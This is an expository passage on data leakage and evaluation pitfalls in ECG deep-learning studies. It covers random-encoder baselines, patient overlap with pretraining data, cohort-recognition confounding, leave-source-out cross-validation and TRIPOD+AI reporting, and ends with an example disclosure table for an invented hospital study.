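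The random encoder did surprisingly well on EchoNext, with a macro-AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.791 for the best pretrained encoder and 0.714 for the worst. For heart rhythms in PTB-XL, however, it reached only 0.787, while the best pretrained encoder reached 0.968. In a further test of 36 random encoders on EchoNext, convolutional networks averaged 0.77 and transformers 0.73, so comparing against a weak random network would overstate the benefit of pretraining.

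In the heart-failure test, the random encoder scored 0.78 and the two best pretrained encoders scored 0.83. The training data for all five pretrained encoders included ECGs from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the test patients came from Massachusetts General Hospital, also in Boston. Some patients may be in both datasets, but the gap between the random encoder and the best pretrained ones suggests that this overlap raised scores by at most about 0.05, and probably much less.

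### What patient separation leaves unsolved

A model may be able to identify a patient's hospital from the data even if it was not trained on any of the test patients. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 test patients, and 30% of them have the disease at one hospital but only 5% at the other. A model that gave every patient at the first hospital the same high score, and every patient at the second the same low score, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.72 but an AUROC of 0.5 within each hospital. Splitting by patient does not prevent this, but reporting the AUROC for each hospital reveals it.

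Neural networks can recognise which cohort an ECG comes from. Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff trained one on 70,075 ECGs from four Danish cohorts and UK Biobank, and it identified the right cohort for 93.4% of them. Its F1 score was lower, at 77.1%, probably because it did worse on the smaller cohorts. The researchers could not explain this accuracy by the ECG device, the software or patient characteristics such as age, sex and other illnesses.

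Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues found that recognising the cohort biased a model's predictions when the outcome was hard to detect from the ECG, such as diabetes, and its frequency varied between cohorts. They found no bias when the outcome was equally common in all cohorts or was easy to detect, such as sex. They recommend training a baseline model to distinguish the cohorts, to find out how strong the confounding could be.

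In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen and colleagues measured how much the choice of cross-validation method matters when a model moves to a new hospital or region. They grouped 103,438 ECGs into five sources, three Chinese, one American and one mainly German. They held out each source in turn for the final test and used the other four for development.

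The researchers estimated the AUROC within the four development sources in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation pooled the recordings and split them at random into four folds. Leave-source-out cross-validation trained on three sources and tested on the fourth, leaving out each source once. The researchers then trained a model on all four sources and compared both estimates with its actual AUROC on the fifth. The table shows the estimate minus the actual AUROC, averaged over the five final tests and over diagnoses. The spread is the standard deviation across those tests.

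| Model | Ordinary: average error | Ordinary: spread | Leave-source-out: average error | Leave-source-out: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | 0.033 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

Ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic for every model. Leave-source-out estimates were close to correct on average, but individual estimates could be quite inaccurate, especially for the residual network. The averages are also uncertain because there were only five final tests. The transformer's negative error may arise because leave-source-out cross-validation trains on three sources, while the final model trains on four.

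Patient overlap could explain part of the optimism, because most of the data had no patient numbers and ordinary cross-validation did not use them. The effect is probably small. In PTB-XL and Shandong, the two sources with counts of repeats, shared patients would affect about 5,500 recordings, or 5% of the total. The American and other Chinese sources may add more.

A more likely cause is that the sources differ. Leinonen and colleagues trained a residual network on the ECG, age and sex, and it identified the source of 96.9% of recordings. A network trained on the diagnoses alone identified 62.5%, and always naming the largest source would be right for 42.4%. Some of the clues may be trivial. The researchers padded short recordings with zeros to make them all about 16 seconds long, so the network could use the original length, which typically differs between sources.

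### Newer results from several hospitals

*ECG-LabWAS* trained its model on patients from one American emergency department and applied it unchanged to 115,921 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The change in AUROC varied by lab result, which a single average would not show. For raised NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, the AUROC was 0.841 at the first hospital and 0.838 at the second. For high potassium, it fell from 0.715 to 0.637, and for a high white blood cell count, it rose from 0.662 to 0.692.

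The second hospital may not be completely new to the model either. Liu and colleagues started from an encoder called ECGFounder. According to the survey by Berger and colleagues, ECGFounder's developers pretrained it on the Harvard-Emory database, which includes another Boston hospital. Some of the test patients could therefore have been in the pretraining data, even though none were in the final model's training data.

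*CardioLoom* shows how a model's lead can shrink on outside cohorts. On the hospital's own test set, CardioLoom had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.624, averaged over diagnoses, and a competing encoder, DeepECG-SSL, had 0.615. Across 203 combinations of diagnosis and outside cohort, the averages were 0.425 and 0.424. The fall from 0.624 to 0.425 is hard to interpret because the outside tests cover other diagnoses and this measure depends on how common each diagnosis is. Comparing the two encoders is fairer because both were given the same tests, and CardioLoom's lead fell from 0.009 to 0.001.

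The share of wrong label decisions can even make a model look better when its F1 score has fallen. In *Contrastive Learning for Multi Label ECG Classification* (2026), this share fell from 6.8% to 5.4% at a different institution, while the F1 score fell from 0.503 to 0.484. Two diagnoses had no cases there. For one of them, left atrial enlargement, the model had an accuracy of 91.1%, which means it raised a false alarm for 8.9% of the ECGs.

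*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) reserved whole sites for external validation. Its 17,529 patients came from ten sites in three American health systems. Seven sites supplied 10,142 patients for training and 3,295 for internal validation, and the three reserved sites supplied the other 4,092. Each reserved site belongs to a health system that also supplied training data, so a patient could have visited both a training site and a test site. Comparing patient identifiers across the sites in each system would show whether any did. The external validation also doesn't measure how the model would perform in a fourth health system.

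### What reporting guidelines ask

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. Its glossary says that there should be "no overlap in participants between the training and evaluation data". The items to report include the sources of the development and test data, how researchers divided the data, the number of participants in each analysis, confidence intervals, and any differences in performance between hospitals.

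No item in the checklist mentions pretraining data or requires the number of shared patients. Researchers could describe the patients used to train their probe and answer every item without disclosing that the encoder was pretrained on data from the test patients. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist covers reporting and does not judge quality, for which they refer readers to a companion tool, PROBAST+AI.

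Researchers should also publish the exact list of recordings in each group, if the data-use agreement allows it. Berger and colleagues found that a standard download command had silently skipped files, leaving different machines with different incomplete copies of PTB-XL and two other collections. They now supply software that compares every file with a published checksum.

The table below is a disclosure for the invented hospital study of weak hearts. The last column gives the closest TRIPOD+AI item.

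| What to disclose | Example | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Detect a weakly pumping heart in adults with no earlier ECG at the hospital | 3b |
| Patient identities | 101,870 patient numbers, merged into 100,640 people; 140 people without a birth date, so some duplicates may remain | 7 |
| Choice of test patients | SHA-256 hash of the merged number, fixed before pretraining: 15% test, 10% validation, 75% training | 12a |
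| Patients and ECGs in each group | Training: 75,510 patients, 309,400 ECGs. Validation: 10,020 patients, 41,200 ECGs. Test: 15,110 patients, 61,700 ECGs | 21 |
| Encoder's pretraining data | ECG signals of the training group only, without reports or labels | None |
| Test patients also used in development | Pretraining: 0. Training: 0. Tuning and model selection: 0 | None |
| Normalisation and feature selection | Averages from training patients only; no feature selection | 7, 12b |
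| Rare cases | Oversampled in the training set, after the split | 13 |
| Tuning | All settings and the threshold fixed on validation patients; test set scored once | 12c |
| Test recordings | First ECG within 14 days of a heart ultrasound, one per patient: 3,750 patients, 330 with a weak heart | 20a |
| Main result | AUROC 0.86 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.89), from 2,000 resamples of patients | 23a |
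| Random-encoder baseline | AUROC 0.81 (0.78 to 0.84); difference 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) on the same resamples | 12e |
| Another hospital | Different region: 2,900 patients, 210 with a weak heart; AUROC 0.82 (0.78 to 0.86) | 16, 23b |
| Patients shared with that hospital | 12 found by comparing hashed names and birth dates, all dropped before scoring | None |
| Access | Splitting software public; patient lists available to approved users | 18e, 18f |
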